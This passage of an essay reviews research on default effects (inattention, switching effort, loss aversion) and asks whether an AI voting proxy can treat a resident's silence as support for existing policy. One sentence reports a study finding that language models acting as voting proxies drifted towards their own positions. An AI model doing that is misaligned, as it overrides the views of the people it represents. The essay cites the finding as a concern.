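Choukhmane also looked at 86 firms that already enrolled people automatically and then raised the default contribution. When the default rose from 3 to 6 percent of pay, the share of new employees contributing only 1 or 2 percent went up by about 3 percentage points, and the share contributing nothing also rose. The threshold model explains this result. An employee who would like to save 1 percent may accept 3 because the difference isn't worth the effort of changing it, but 6 percent is far enough from what she wants to make her act. In Choukhmane's model, loss aversion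 instead predicts that fewer people would choose very low rates. So some of the employees who had stayed at 3 percent had wanted a lower rate, and their employer found this out only by raising the default.

*What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?* (Choukhmane and de Silva, 2024) found an even larger gap between how people invest their pensions and how they want to invest them. It compared the active choices people made under different default funds, and estimated that 94 percent of investors would prefer to own some stocks if participating took no effort. In its model, an adjustment cost of about $160 was enough to explain the gap. The 94 percent figure depends on treating people who made an active choice as a guide to those who didn't. Still, anyone who inferred investors' preferences from their accounts would probably greatly overestimate how many dislike stocks.

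### People who never looked

The retirement estimates combine inattention with the other costs. Two studies of other markets try to separate them.

In *Power to Choose?*, Hortaçsu, Madanizadeh and Puller (2017) followed about 192,000 household electricity meters in Texas from January 2002 to April 2006. The default supplier usually charged more than at least one competitor, and the power was equally reliable with every supplier. Switching took about 15 minutes on an official website and would have saved the average household around $100 in the first year. About two-thirds of households never left the default supplier.

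The researchers could see which households switched but not which had considered switching, so they estimated a two-stage model. Each month a household either considers the alternatives or doesn't, and if it does, it picks the supplier it likes best. They found that the default supplier's average customer considered the alternatives in only about 2 percent of months, or once every four to five years.

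In a typical month, about 1 percent of the default supplier's customers left. Together, the two figures imply that about two of every hundred customers considered leaving and one of them did. Of the 99 who stayed, 98 hadn't considered it that month.

Staying for four years is better evidence than staying for a month, because the household has had more chances to look. If every household had the same 2 percent chance of looking each month, a little over a third would not have looked in four years. These would be about half of the households that never left. The true share is probably higher, because some households are less attentive than others and would be overrepresented among those who never looked.

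Some of the inertia did reflect an opinion. Households that looked at the alternatives still valued the default supplier's brand at about $60 a month in the early years, though this fell to less than $15 by the fifth year. Hortaçsu and colleagues suggest that people initially believed the default supplier was better and learned from experience that it wasn't. A household that looked and stayed for this reason did prefer its default, though perhaps because it wrongly thought the default supplier's power was more reliable.

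The other study concerns Medicare Part D, which offers older Americans prescription drug cover through competing private plans. The best plan for a person changes as her health and the plans change, yet only about 10 percent of people switch in a given year, Heiss, McFadden and colleagues report in *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*. Like the Texas researchers, they modelled attention and choice as separate stages. In the version published in 2021, they concluded that inattention is an important source of inertia, and that switching costs also matter, especially for people who are less able or willing to choose carefully.

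An earlier version, which used claims from 2007 to 2010, included a simulation in which Heiss and colleagues removed all switching costs from their model. Switching and overspending improved only moderately. If the same holds for voting, most people will still not use a proxy's single-tap option for stating a view, because the effort of submitting one was not what stopped them.

In both markets, attention tended to follow an unwelcome event. Texans were most likely to look in the month after a large bill, and the Medicare patients were more likely to pay attention when their plan got worse or their overspending was more obvious. But in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2021) studied people on low incomes in the same Medicare programme and found that active choice was rare and appeared largely random. Temporary changes in a person's attention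 accounted for two-thirds of the variation in active choice. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues estimate that when something outside these people's control changed their default plan from one year to the next, 96 percent followed the new default. It is very unlikely that all of them had changed their minds about which plan was best.

More people speak up when the choice is simple. In *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter studied the introduction of automatic pension enrolment for low-income employees in Germany. It raised participation by 23 percentage points, but most people actively opted out. Staying enrolled is better evidence of a preference in Germany than in Texas, although the default effect was stronger among people who did not know their enrolment status.

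### Slowing people down and hurrying them up

If people keep defaults to save effort, changing how much effort a decision takes should change how often they keep them. Ortmann, Ryvkin and colleagues tested this with an insurance game in *Defaults and cognitive effort* (2023). According to their 2021 working paper, *Defaults with Misaligned Incentives*, 202 students in Sydney each played 12 rounds, choosing in each how many of four risks to insure against. Some started each round with no insurance as the default, and others with full insurance.

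Students who could go at their own pace took about 16 seconds per decision. They insured 2.07 risks on average when the default was no insurance, and 2.57 when it was full insurance. Other students had to spend exactly 45 seconds on every decision, so accepting the default saved them no time. They insured an average of 2.33 and 2.26 risks under the same two defaults, a difference that could be due to chance.

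The compulsory wait didn't change who had set the default or what a student would give up by leaving it. If students had been following advice or avoiding a loss, the default should have kept affecting them. The default made a significantly bigger difference to students who went at their own pace than to those who had to wait, though the experiment was too small to show that the effect vanished completely. The difference suggests that many of the students who kept the default at their own pace didn't think the question was worth another half a minute.

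In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) gave participants either two seconds or as long as they liked to decide whether to give a ten-cent bonus they had earned to charity. They pooled data from all their experiments, with 2,359 participants.

| Time to decide | Donated when giving was the default | Donated when keeping the money was the default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds | 78% | 33% | 45 points |
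| Unlimited | 61% | 51% | 10 points |

Two seconds may have been too short for some people to read the question and click, in which case the computer would have recorded a default they never chose. Ortmann and colleagues give this as a reason for not rushing their own participants. One result from White and colleagues' largest experiment is consistent with this problem. Among people with two seconds, the gap was 65 points for those who hadn't been warned of the limit and 46 points for those who had. But the unwarned participants didn't report feeling any less able to respond.

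If the page did move on before some people could answer, we learn less from the experiment about how people think under pressure, but it illustrates the silent voter's situation well, because the records would show a choice for someone who had not made one.

Time and mental effort don't always affect whether people keep a default. White and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, on light bulbs and hotel amenities, in which taking longer didn't weaken the default. Even the quick participants took about 20 seconds or more, so perhaps nobody was in a hurry. But White and colleagues also cite a study in which giving people something else to think about didn't change how often they kept the default. That result is harder to reconcile with the idea that defaults work by saving effort.

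### Why a vote gives people less reason to speak

A Texan who spent 15 minutes switching suppliers got the whole saving, but a voter who spends 15 minutes studying a parking rule usually doesn't change the result. Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that because one vote is so unlikely to decide an election, the expected benefit of becoming informed is tiny, so a sensible person may not bother. Political scientists call this rational ignorance.

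In the threshold model, the benefit of speaking up becomes *b* multiplied by the chance that the person's vote decides the outcome. If repeal would be worth $100 to Ana and that chance is one in 10,000, her expected gain from voting for repeal is one cent. If nobody has more than $100 to gain, and everyone values the effort of forming a view at more than a cent, everyone stays silent and exactly half of them want repeal. Silence then gives no information about whether a resident wants the parking rule repealed, even if every resident knows about the vote.

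Real voters aren't so calculating, or few would vote. Some vote out of duty or because they enjoy taking a side. Others care about their neighbours, which makes the possible benefit much larger. If repeal were worth $10 to each of 50,000 residents, the total would be $500,000, and a one in 10,000 chance of bringing it about would be worth $50. A public-spirited resident could reasonably think that worth an hour of study. But a sense of duty may get a person to the polling station without getting her to study every measure on the ballot, and she seems likely to skip the one on parking.

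An AI proxy makes it easier for Ana to state a view, since she could do it in one sentence, but not much easier to form one unless it also explains the issue to her. The proxy could even reduce her attention to politics if she comes to rely on it as Caplin and Martin's participants relied on a good default.

A vote also differs from an electricity contract in that people who like the current arrangement may have a reason to speak up. A customer who likes her supplier doesn't need to tell anyone, but a resident who likes the parking rule may well want to tell her proxy, which might otherwise abstain or vote for repeal. Suppose everyone attends to the question, and people on both sides speak up whenever they have more than 60 at stake. Then 60 percent stay silent, and exactly half of them want the change. Silence in this case shows that a person's view is weak, but not which side she favors.

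If supporters of the rule know that the proxy will count their silence as support, they can stop speaking up, and the share of silent people who want repeal returns to 37.5 percent. Silence would then be some evidence of support for the rule, but only because supporters knew how the proxy worked, which Ana may not know.

### Does silence at least show that the issue matters little?

Someone who defends counting silence as support for existing policy could accept all this and still reply that people speak up about things that matter to them. On this view, if Ana has never mentioned parking, she can't mind the rule much, so a wrong vote would do her little harm.

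For people who are paying attention, the reply is mostly right. If everyone in the original example pays attention, nobody who stays silent would gain more than $60 from the change. Dev is an exception, since he would gain $100 at a cost of only $60, but people like him have at least noticed the issue and might respond to a reminder.

The reply fails for people who aren't paying attention. If 20 percent of the population would gain more than 60 from the change, but only one person in five is paying attention, only 4 percent speak up. The other 16 percent stay silent, so one in six silent people would have asked for the change if they had been paying attention. A proxy can't infer from their silence that the issue matters little to them, because they would have been silent however much it mattered.

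The defender can answer that people notice what affects them, and the large electricity bills in Texas support this up to a point. Suppose people with more than 60 to gain are twice as likely as everyone else to attend to the choice, so that two in five of them do. Then 8 percent of people speak up, about 46 percent of the silent still want the change, and 13 percent of the silent would gain more than 60 from it. Attention would have to follow people's interests much more closely than this for the argument to hold, and in Texas most households didn't act to save $100 a year.

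Opting out is also harder for some people than for others. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* describes a retirement plan whose default was probably a poor choice for employees, because the employer matched only contributions above 12 percent of pay. Employees who stayed at the default earned about a third less than the relationship between pay and contributions among the other employees would predict. The paper suggests that low-paid employees may face higher psychological barriers to making an active decision. Hortaçsu and colleagues likewise found more inertia in neighbourhoods with lower incomes, less education and more elderly residents. A resident who works nights and struggles to read the council's notices may stay silent about a rule that is worse for her than for the neighbour who complains.

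Even where the reply is right, it supports only the claim that a mistaken vote would do Ana little harm. It gives the proxy no reason to choose one side over the other. A resident who has read about the repeal and would gain slightly from it, but doesn't make the effort to say so, still has a weak preference for repeal.

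## The third explanation: giving up the default feels like a loss

Under Johnson and Goldstein's third explanation of default effects, Ana might want to keep the parking rule because repeal would take something away from her, even if she knows all about the repeal, finds it easy to state a view, and has no interest in the council's advice.

A person's reference point is the state against which she counts changes as gains or losses. Zamir (2012) notes that this is usually, but not always, the status quo. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in 1979 to explain how people choose between gambles. Their *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (1991) extended it to choices with certain outcomes, such as whether to swap one possession for another.

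### A model of leaving the default

Let *G* be the value of what a person would gain by leaving the default, and *L* the value of what she would lose. In a simple version of Tversky and Kahneman's model, she leaves only if *G* is greater than λ*L*, where λ (lambda) is the weight she puts on losses. If λ is 1, she weighs gains and losses equally. If λ is 2, she leaves only if the gain is more than twice as large as the loss.

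Suppose the parking rule sets a two-hour limit outside Ana's building. Repeal would let her sister leave a car there all weekend, which is worth $150 to Ana, but would make it harder for Ana to park after work, which she counts as a $100 loss. If she weighs the gain and the loss equally, she is $50 better off with repeal. If λ is 2, the loss counts as $200 and she wants to keep the rule.

Suppose λ is 2 for everyone and *G*/*L* is spread evenly from 0 to 3 across the population. The two thirds of people with a ratio of 2 or less stay with the default. Half of those who stay have a ratio between 1 and 2, so they would change if they weighed gains and losses equally.

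Unlike the Texans who never looked at another electricity supplier, these people have considered the change and don't want it. So they have a preference, but it is harder to say whether a proxy should care that they would want the change if they weighed losses and gains equally.

### Three founding studies

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. In one, students had to choose between four investments for an inheritance. Some inherited cash, while others inherited a portfolio already invested mostly in one of the four and read that the cost of changing it was insignificant. Among students who inherited cash, 32 percent chose municipal bonds, compared with 47 percent of those whose portfolio was already mostly in bonds and 21 percent of those whose portfolio was mostly in something else.

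The groups were small, sometimes fewer than 20 students, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled their results to estimate the average advantage of being the status quo. In their election example, if two candidates would tie when neither held office, an incumbent would win 59 to 41. The bias was larger when students had weaker preferences between the options. This is a problem for a proxy because people with weak preferences are probably also the ones who stay silent.

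Two of the questions are closer to a vote on parking. In the first, students acted as a water commissioner dividing a limited supply between a town and its farmers during a drought. They all had the same information about demand, but the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, depending on the version of the question. The students gave the town an average of 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet, respectively. They moved a long way from the inherited policy, but it still affected what they chose.

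In the second, students ran a consulting firm that could move between an older office building and a newer, better-located one, with the landlord paying for the move. On the same scale, the newer building was worth about 10 percent of the rent to students who would be moving into it and about 22 percent to students who would be moving out. The second figure is a little over twice the first, consistent with a λ of about 2.

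Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real decisions by Harvard employees, only about 3 percent of whom changed their health insurance plan in a typical year. That could mean they were happy with their plans, so the researchers compared them with new employees of the same age, who had no plan to keep. Among people aged 32 to 41, 12 percent of recent joiners chose the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 33 percent of those who had enrolled before 1980. When a cheaper version of that plan appeared, 466 people switched to it from the standard version. Loss aversion would explain why they chose it over the other new plans, since it let them keep their choice of doctor, but it was also the easiest new plan to understand.

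The second study, *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions* (1993), reports the laboratory version of the car insurance choice, in which making the full right to sue the default raised its uptake by 30 points. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues explain such results partly through perceptions of loss. A driver who starts with the full right sees switching to a cheaper policy as gaining money but losing legal protection. A driver who starts with the limited right sees the opposite trade. If both dislike losses more than they like gains, both keep their default.

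These choices were hypothetical, and Johnson, Hershey and colleagues cite the real insurance market to illustrate the same effects. But real drivers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania also had forms to fill in and might have trusted their state government's advice. The 30-point gap in the laboratory is therefore better evidence for loss aversion than the larger gap between the states, although some people in the laboratory could also have read the default as advice.

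The third study, Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel's *Loss aversion and status quo label bias* (2010), found that people considered a public policy more attractive when it was labelled the status quo. The policy's advantages and disadvantages predicted how attractive people would find it, and a model of their aversion to what they might lose if another policy replaced it predicted how much the label would add. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel argue that their design rules out other explanations for the effect, but they accept that these may be right in other settings.

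This study is the most relevant of the three to Ana because it shows that people can be reluctant to lose a policy as well as a possession. It also gives a proxy reason to be careful about how it asks for her view, since she could answer "Should the city keep its existing two-hour limit?" differently from "Should the city have a two-hour limit?"

### Is it really loss aversion?

In the standard demonstration of loss aversion, experimenters give some people a mug, and those people then want much more money to part with it than others will pay for one. Economists call this the endowment effect. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, attributed both this effect and the preference for the status quo to loss aversion.

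The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker argue in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018) that experiments of this kind confuse loss aversion with inertia, a tendency to leave things as they are. Someone who keeps her mug avoids a loss, but she also avoids doing anything, and the experiment doesn't show which of these she cares about. Gal has also argued that the reasoning is circular, because researchers use loss aversion to explain the endowment effect and then use the endowment effect as evidence of loss aversion.

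Collins's *The case against loss aversion* reports that Gal went further in an accompanying *Scientific American* article, denying that people have any general bias towards avoiding losses. The academic paper calls for a more contextual view of when losses matter more than gains, which leaves room for loss aversion in some situations. Social Science Space's *Case Re-opened* describes six experiments that support a contextual view. People weighed losses and gains differently when the researchers changed the stakes or which option would preserve the status quo.

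Samuelson and Zeckhauser's results already gave some support to the critics. Students favoured the status quo even in questions that did not mention gains or losses, such as how to divide a safety budget or which colour of car to buy. Samuelson and Zeckhauser concluded that status quo bias was "consistent with, but not solely prompted by, loss aversion". In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues repeated four of the questions with two samples of just over 300 Americans. They found the bias in the budget, investment and job questions, but little support for it in the car question. So the best remaining example of the bias without an obvious loss is the safety budget, where students may have assumed that whoever set the old budget had a good reason.

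Another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's examples suggests that many people keep a default without a particular loss in mind. American academics could make one free change a year to how they divided their pension contributions between two funds, and almost all of those surveyed knew this. Only 28 percent had ever made a change. Those who had usually had a reason, but very few of the others could give a particular reason for staying. If the others had feared a loss, more of them should have been able to name it.

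Defenders of loss aversion answered Gal and Rucker with new data from five samples, which showed loss aversion among people at every level of knowledge and experience, though it was weaker among those who knew more. Car buyers who knew a lot about fuel economy, for instance, were less loss averse about fuel economy but not about comfort. The defenders suggest that people who know little about something are more likely to construct a preference on the spot, and that this increases loss aversion. If the same is true of politics, a person who has never thought about parking will favor the status quo especially strongly when somebody first asks her about it.

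The largest recent attempt to measure λ supports the defenders. Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955. But Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2024), in *A meta-analysis of loss aversion in risky contexts*, reanalysed data from a smaller set of gambling experiments and estimated λ at only 1.31.

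The difference between the two estimates greatly affects what a proxy could infer. With λ at 1.31, 44 percent of the population in the earlier example would stay with the default, and about a quarter of those who stayed would switch if they weighed gains and losses equally. With λ at 1.955, 65 percent would stay, and about half of them would switch. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's pooled results fit the lower estimate better. A third of people in the example prefer the default when they weigh gains and losses equally, and the pooled results imply that an option with this much support would attract about 45 percent of people as the status quo. The model reproduces that share with λ at about 1.34. This value depends on how the example distributes gains and losses across people, so it shouldn't be taken as a third estimate.

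Neither average measures how strongly Ana would feel about losing a parking rule. On balance, the evidence suggests that people often weigh losses more heavily than gains, by an amount that depends on the person and the situation. It doesn't show that everyone who keeps a default does so for this reason.

### Why this is the best case for acceptance

If loss aversion explains why a person stays with existing policy, a proxy has better grounds for voting to keep it than under either of the other explanations. A loss-averse Ana would mind if the city repealed the rule, whereas a deferential Ana would support repeal if the council recommended it, and an inattentive Ana may have no attitude to the rule.

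A proxy could easily miss this if it worked out her vote from her other opinions. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its original recipe with a sweeter one. As Samuelson and Zeckhauser recount, consumers had preferred the new drink by a large margin in blind taste tests, and even loyal Coke drinkers had liked it better. Once people knew which drink was which, the old one outsold the new one by three to one. The blind tests measured how much people liked the taste, but not how attached they were to the drink they already had.

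Like a blind taste test, a prediction based on Ana's views about taxes and schools can leave out her attachment to what she already has. It might be correct that a city without the rule would suit her values better, but not account for how much she would resent losing a parking space she relies on. If the proxy counted her silence as support for existing policy, it would at least tend to spare her a loss.

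A whole community's attachment of this kind can also deserve respect. The West German government once had to move a small town to make way for a coal mine, and offered to rebuild it in a similar valley nearby. Planners suggested scores of layouts. The townspeople picked one extraordinarily like their existing winding streets, which had grown up over centuries without a plan. Samuelson and Zeckhauser think the old layout was probably inefficient, but the people who would live there wanted it, and overruling them for the sake of better traffic flow would have been presumptuous.

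However, the townspeople knew their streets and told the government what they wanted, and Coke drinkers knew what they had lost. Ana's proxy has to guess that she feels the same attachment, and there are two objections to treating that attachment as acceptance of the rule.

### A wish that depends on history

The first objection is that a loss-averse person would often have favoured the opposite policy if it had been the one in force. Suppose the city had never had a parking limit and was voting on whether to introduce one. Ana would lose her sister's weekend parking, worth $150, and gain an easier time finding a space, worth $100. With λ at 2, she would vote against the limit, even though she supports it when the city already has it.

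The same calculation for the whole population, with λ at 2 and the ratio again ranging evenly from 0 to 3, gives four groups.

| Value of having no rule, divided by value of having it | Share of people | If the rule is in force | If the city never had it | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1/6 | Keep it | Introduce it | Prefer the rule |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1/6 | Keep it | Stay without it | Prefer the rule |
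| 1 to 2 | 1/3 | Keep it | Stay without it | Prefer no rule |
| Above 2 | 1/3 | Repeal it | Stay without it | Prefer no rule |

Half the population would back whichever policy was in force. Two thirds want to keep the rule, but only a quarter of them would have voted to introduce it. A proxy that reported all of those two thirds as supporters of parking limits would be right about what they want now but misleading about what they think of parking limits.

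A survey of Californian electricity customers found preferences that looked much like this. In *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991) asked two groups to choose between six combinations of price and reliability. In the group that had much more reliable service, 60.2 percent chose the combination they had, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with less reliable service, 58.3 percent chose what they had and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable service. Some customers may have adapted to their service in ways that made it better for them, but the two groups are unlikely to have had such different needs from the start.

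Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect such preferences in *The Reversal Test* (2006), which is mainly about whether people should use technology to increase human intelligence. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, they suggest asking her whether it would also be bad to decrease it. If she says yes, she needs to explain why the present amount is about the best one. Without a good explanation, we can reasonably suspect that she favours it merely because it is the present amount.

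Suppose Ana dislikes both a three-hour limit and a one-hour limit. She might have a good reason. Perhaps local dentists schedule appointments around the two-hour limit, or her neighbours have paid for garages because they couldn't park outside all day. Changing the rule would then do real harm, which is a reason to keep it even for someone who weighs gains and losses equally. But if all she can say is that two hours feels right, she would probably have felt the same about three hours if the city had chosen that instead.

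Ana's preference still has some worth even if it fails the reversal test. Many people are fond of their home town and would have been equally fond of another if they had grown up there, and nobody thinks that is a reason to move them. But failing the test weakens the claim that Ana has judged the rule and found it good. It also makes counting silence as support somewhat self-confirming, because she would come to support whatever policy the city adopted.

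A proxy cannot use the reversal test on someone who stays silent. Ana would have been just as silent in a city that had never had a parking limit, and a proxy that always backed existing policy would have voted in her name against introducing one. The test can help only if the proxy asks her about the alternatives, and then it no longer needs to interpret her silence.

### Losing a rule she has never heard of

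The second objection is that Ana can't be reluctant to give up a rule she doesn't know exists, because it isn't part of her reference point. The investors in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiment had read which shares they owned, and people in Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel's study saw a label identifying the policy in force.

Ana may still benefit from the rule without knowing about it. Suppose she always finds a space after work and has never wondered why. If the city repealed it, she would soon notice that the spaces had gone, and she might be angry. So the proxy might have a good reason to vote against repeal, but that reason would come from her parking outside her building every evening, not from her silence. She might be just as unaware of the rule, and just as silent, if she had no car and therefore no space to lose.

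Her reference point may even be the opposite of existing policy. If Ana wrongly believes that anyone can park outside her building all day, the first fine will feel like a loss, and repeal will seem to restore something she always had. A proxy that assumed her reference point was current law would then wrongly give the extra weight to keeping the restriction instead of repealing it.

Silence isn't a sign of loss aversion even when people know about the rule, because people who dislike losses should be especially keen to speak up when they could lose from a vote. In the earlier example, people speak up if they have more than 60 at stake, and the effect of repeal on them ranges evenly from a loss of 100 to a gain of 100. If losses count double, the 35 percent of people who would lose more than 30 speak up for the rule, and the 20 percent who would gain more than 60 speak up for repeal. The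 remaining 45 percent are silent, and two thirds of them would gain from repeal.

In this example, loss aversion makes silence evidence that a person would like the rule repealed. The result depends on everyone knowing about the vote, and on supporters of the rule not expecting the proxy to count their silence as support. The example also treats repeal as either entirely good or entirely bad for each person, while Ana's case involves some of each. But it shows that even if people hate losing what they have, a proxy can't assume that those who say nothing want to keep it.

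### Should the extra weight count?

Suppose Ana does know about the rule and would be reluctant to lose it. Her proxy still has to decide whether the extra weight she puts on losses is part of her interests or a mistake about them. In the first example, she would gain $150 from repeal and lose $100, but she would oppose it because the loss would feel like $200. The proxy could vote against repeal, as she would, or vote for it and leave her $50 better off.

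Goldin and Reck (2022), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, study this problem for policy-makers who set defaults. They call it normative ambiguity, meaning that the same behaviour could reflect either something that matters to a person's welfare or a mistake. People who keep a default act as if leaving it would make them worse off. *Rationalizations and mistakes* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) notes that this apparent loss may be a real loss of welfare or just a convenient way to model what people do.

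Under loss aversion, the apparent cost is the extra weight on the loss, (λ − 1)*L*, which is $100 for Ana. Let π be the share of that cost that really affects her welfare. Repeal is then worth $50 − $100π to her. It leaves her $50 worse off if the extra pain is entirely real (π = 1), $50 better off if the pain is entirely an illusion (π = 0), and no better or worse off if half of it is real (π = 0.5).

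The proxy can't infer π from Ana's behaviour, because she would oppose repeal whatever the value of π. Goldin and Reck make the same point about defaults in general. People's choices can reveal how they rank the options and how large their apparent costs are, but it is hard to imagine a convincing test of what share of those costs is real.

But how Ana would feel after repeal is relevant. Most of the extra weight looks real if she would spend years circling the block and resenting it, but looks like a mistaken forecast if she would be annoyed for a week and then forget about it. *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, 2006) found that people in a gambling task expected a loss to affect them more than an equal gain, but losing hurt less than they had predicted. Losing a few dollars in a laboratory is very different from losing a parking space,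 so π could well be higher for Ana.

Goldin and Reck show that the best policy can reverse depending on how much of the apparent cost is real. A policy-maker should get people to make an active choice if the apparent costs are mostly not real, but should choose the default that the fewest people would want to leave if enough of them are. Goldin and Reck applied this to one firm's retirement plan in a 2020 version of the paper. They assumed that employees who made an active choice chose well, and found that the best policy switched when about 8 percent of the apparent cost was real, or roughly $160 for the median employee.

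That threshold is specific to the firm, and an employee can change her own pension contribution without changing anyone else's, whereas Ana can't change a parking rule only for herself. Still, the contrast is useful for designing a proxy. The proxy has more reason to ask Ana when less of her reluctance is real, and more reason to protect her from the loss when more of it is real, provided that it has some evidence she would feel one.

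One could object that a proxy should vote as Ana would, so its prediction should include her loss aversion along with everything else about her. If she went to the polling station herself, nobody would discount her vote because she disliked losses too much. A proxy that decided how much of her reluctance was a mistake would instead be voting for what it thought was good for her. Fulay and colleagues found that language models in that role drifted towards their own positions on contested issues.

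The objection is strong against overriding a view Ana has expressed. It is weaker when she has been silent, because the proxy must then predict her vote, and that prediction depends on whether she knows about the rule, what she thinks it gives her, and how the question is worded. A proxy that asks her could tell her about the easier parking and her sister's weekend visits, get her answer, and then tell her which policy is in force to see whether her answer changes.

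## Which explanation the evidence supports

Ana's silence about parking would look the same to her proxy whether she trusted the council, had never thought about the rule, or feared losing her space. To find out why people keep a default, researchers have to change one possible cause, hold everything else fixed, and see whether more people opt out.

An employer could test the three explanations with its pension plan. It might tell half its new staff that a pensions expert had chosen the default contribution, and the other half that a computer had picked it at random. If more people kept the expert's default, some of them must have been treating it as advice. To test whether the effort of opting out matters, the employer could let some people change their contribution with one click and make others post a form. To test loss aversion, it could describe the default to some people as the plan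 they already have, and to others as one of several on offer.

Altmann and colleagues have run experiments on trust, Ortmann and colleagues on effort, and Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel on the status quo label. Their results show that each cause can matter, but not how much of a typical default effect it explains.

Measuring that is difficult, partly because one change can affect several causes. An employee who has to post a form to leave the plan may find it a nuisance and may also suspect that the company wants her to stay.

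People can also have more than one sufficient reason to keep a default. Suppose 100 employees keep theirs. Twenty keep it only because they trust the employer, 20 only because switching requires a form, and 60 for both reasons, either of which would be enough. If the employer announces that it picked the default at random, the first 20 switch. If it instead replaces the form with a click, the second 20 switch. The other 60 switch only if it does both. A researcher who ran the two tests separately would explain only 40 of the 100 choices, and might wrongly attribute the other 60 to loss aversion.

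### Comparing 58 sets of results

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), which combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared an opt-in group with an opt-out group. Making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, uptake averaged about 27 percentage points higher in the opt-out group.

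The results behind that average varied widely. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 of the datasets, had no statistically significant effect in ten, and backfired in two. Sampling error accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation between results. White and colleagues contrast this finding with earlier claims that default effects are "law-like".

To look for reasons, Jachimowicz and colleagues had a graduate student and a research assistant read how each study presented its default. The coders rated how likely the design was to make people see the default as a recommendation (endorsement), find it easier to keep (ease), or feel they already had it (endowment).

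| What the coders rated | Scale | Change in default effect per point | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | 0 to 2 | +0.32 | 0.038 |
| Endowment | 0 or 1 | +0.31 | 0.044 |
| Ease | 0 to 2 | −0.05 | 0.75 |

A study with the highest endorsement rating would typically have an effect 0.64 standard deviations larger than an otherwise similar study with the lowest. The endowment result became marginal (p = 0.081) when the analysis accounted for several results coming from the same study. Even with all three ratings in the model, about 92 percent of the remaining variation was due to something other than chance.

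The bottom row is only weak evidence that people rarely keep defaults to save effort. The coders were guessing what went on in participants' minds from a description of the study, and they agreed only moderately about ease.

The effort needed to leave the default also varied very little across the studies. Jachimowicz and colleagues contrast them with Chile, where people could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later needed a notarised statement. If leaving is about equally easy in nearly every study, we can't learn much from comparing them about what happens when leaving is hard.

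The estimates are also too imprecise to rank the causes. The estimate for ease has a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.34 and 0.24. If the errors in the estimates for endorsement and ease are independent, a gap as large as the one between these estimates would arise about one time in twelve even if the two causes mattered equally.

Jachimowicz and colleagues also found that defaults affected consumer choices more than environmental ones. In Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, members of the team suggest that this is because people care less about, for example, which search engine they use than about the environment. They had no direct measure of how much participants cared, so this is speculation. If it is right, people stick with defaults most often on questions where their opinions are weakest, and parking may be one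 of those questions for Ana.

### How much do unpublished studies matter?

Journals tend to publish striking results, so an average of published studies can exaggerate an effect. If the default effect is smaller than the published average, someone who silently keeps a default is more likely to prefer it than that average would imply.

Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies and estimated that eight were absent from their data. Surprisingly, adding them raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. They suggest that researchers may not bother to report another replication of an effect widely believed to be strong. They also urge caution about these checks, which can be unreliable when results vary this much.

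A wider dispute began in 2022 over nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data, and their correction for missing studies reduced the average to 0.04.

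The second figure averages defaults with very different nudges, such as reminders and labels, so it doesn't mean that defaults have almost no effect. Maier and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults. They also accepted that some nudges may work even if the average one doesn't.

Large experiments with a plan registered in advance are a better guide, because disappointing results are harder to hide. The preregistered replication of the organ donor experiment, for example, found a default effect, but a much smaller one than the original found.

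Selective publication could also distort the comparison between causes. A researcher who designs a study to show that people treat defaults as advice may be more likely to publish it if they do. The studies that coders rate high on endorsement would then have been partly selected for their large effects.

### Which reasons come to mind first

Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, tried to measure all three causes in the same people. Participants imagined that a contractor had finished work on their home and fitted 18 light bulbs. For some participants, these were cheap incandescent bulbs. For others, they were compact fluorescent bulbs, which cost more but use less electricity. The contractor offered to swap the bulbs for the other kind without charging for labour.

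In the first experiment, which had 190 participants after exclusions, 43.8 percent chose incandescent bulbs when those were already fitted, compared with 20.2 percent when fluorescent bulbs were already fitted. Participants then rated how much their choice had been influenced by what the contractor seemed to want, what most people would do, and which option was easier. None of these ratings predicted who kept the default.

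The thoughts participants listed before choosing were a much better guide to their choices. People tended to think earlier and more often of reasons in favour of the bulbs they already had, and those who did were more likely to keep them.

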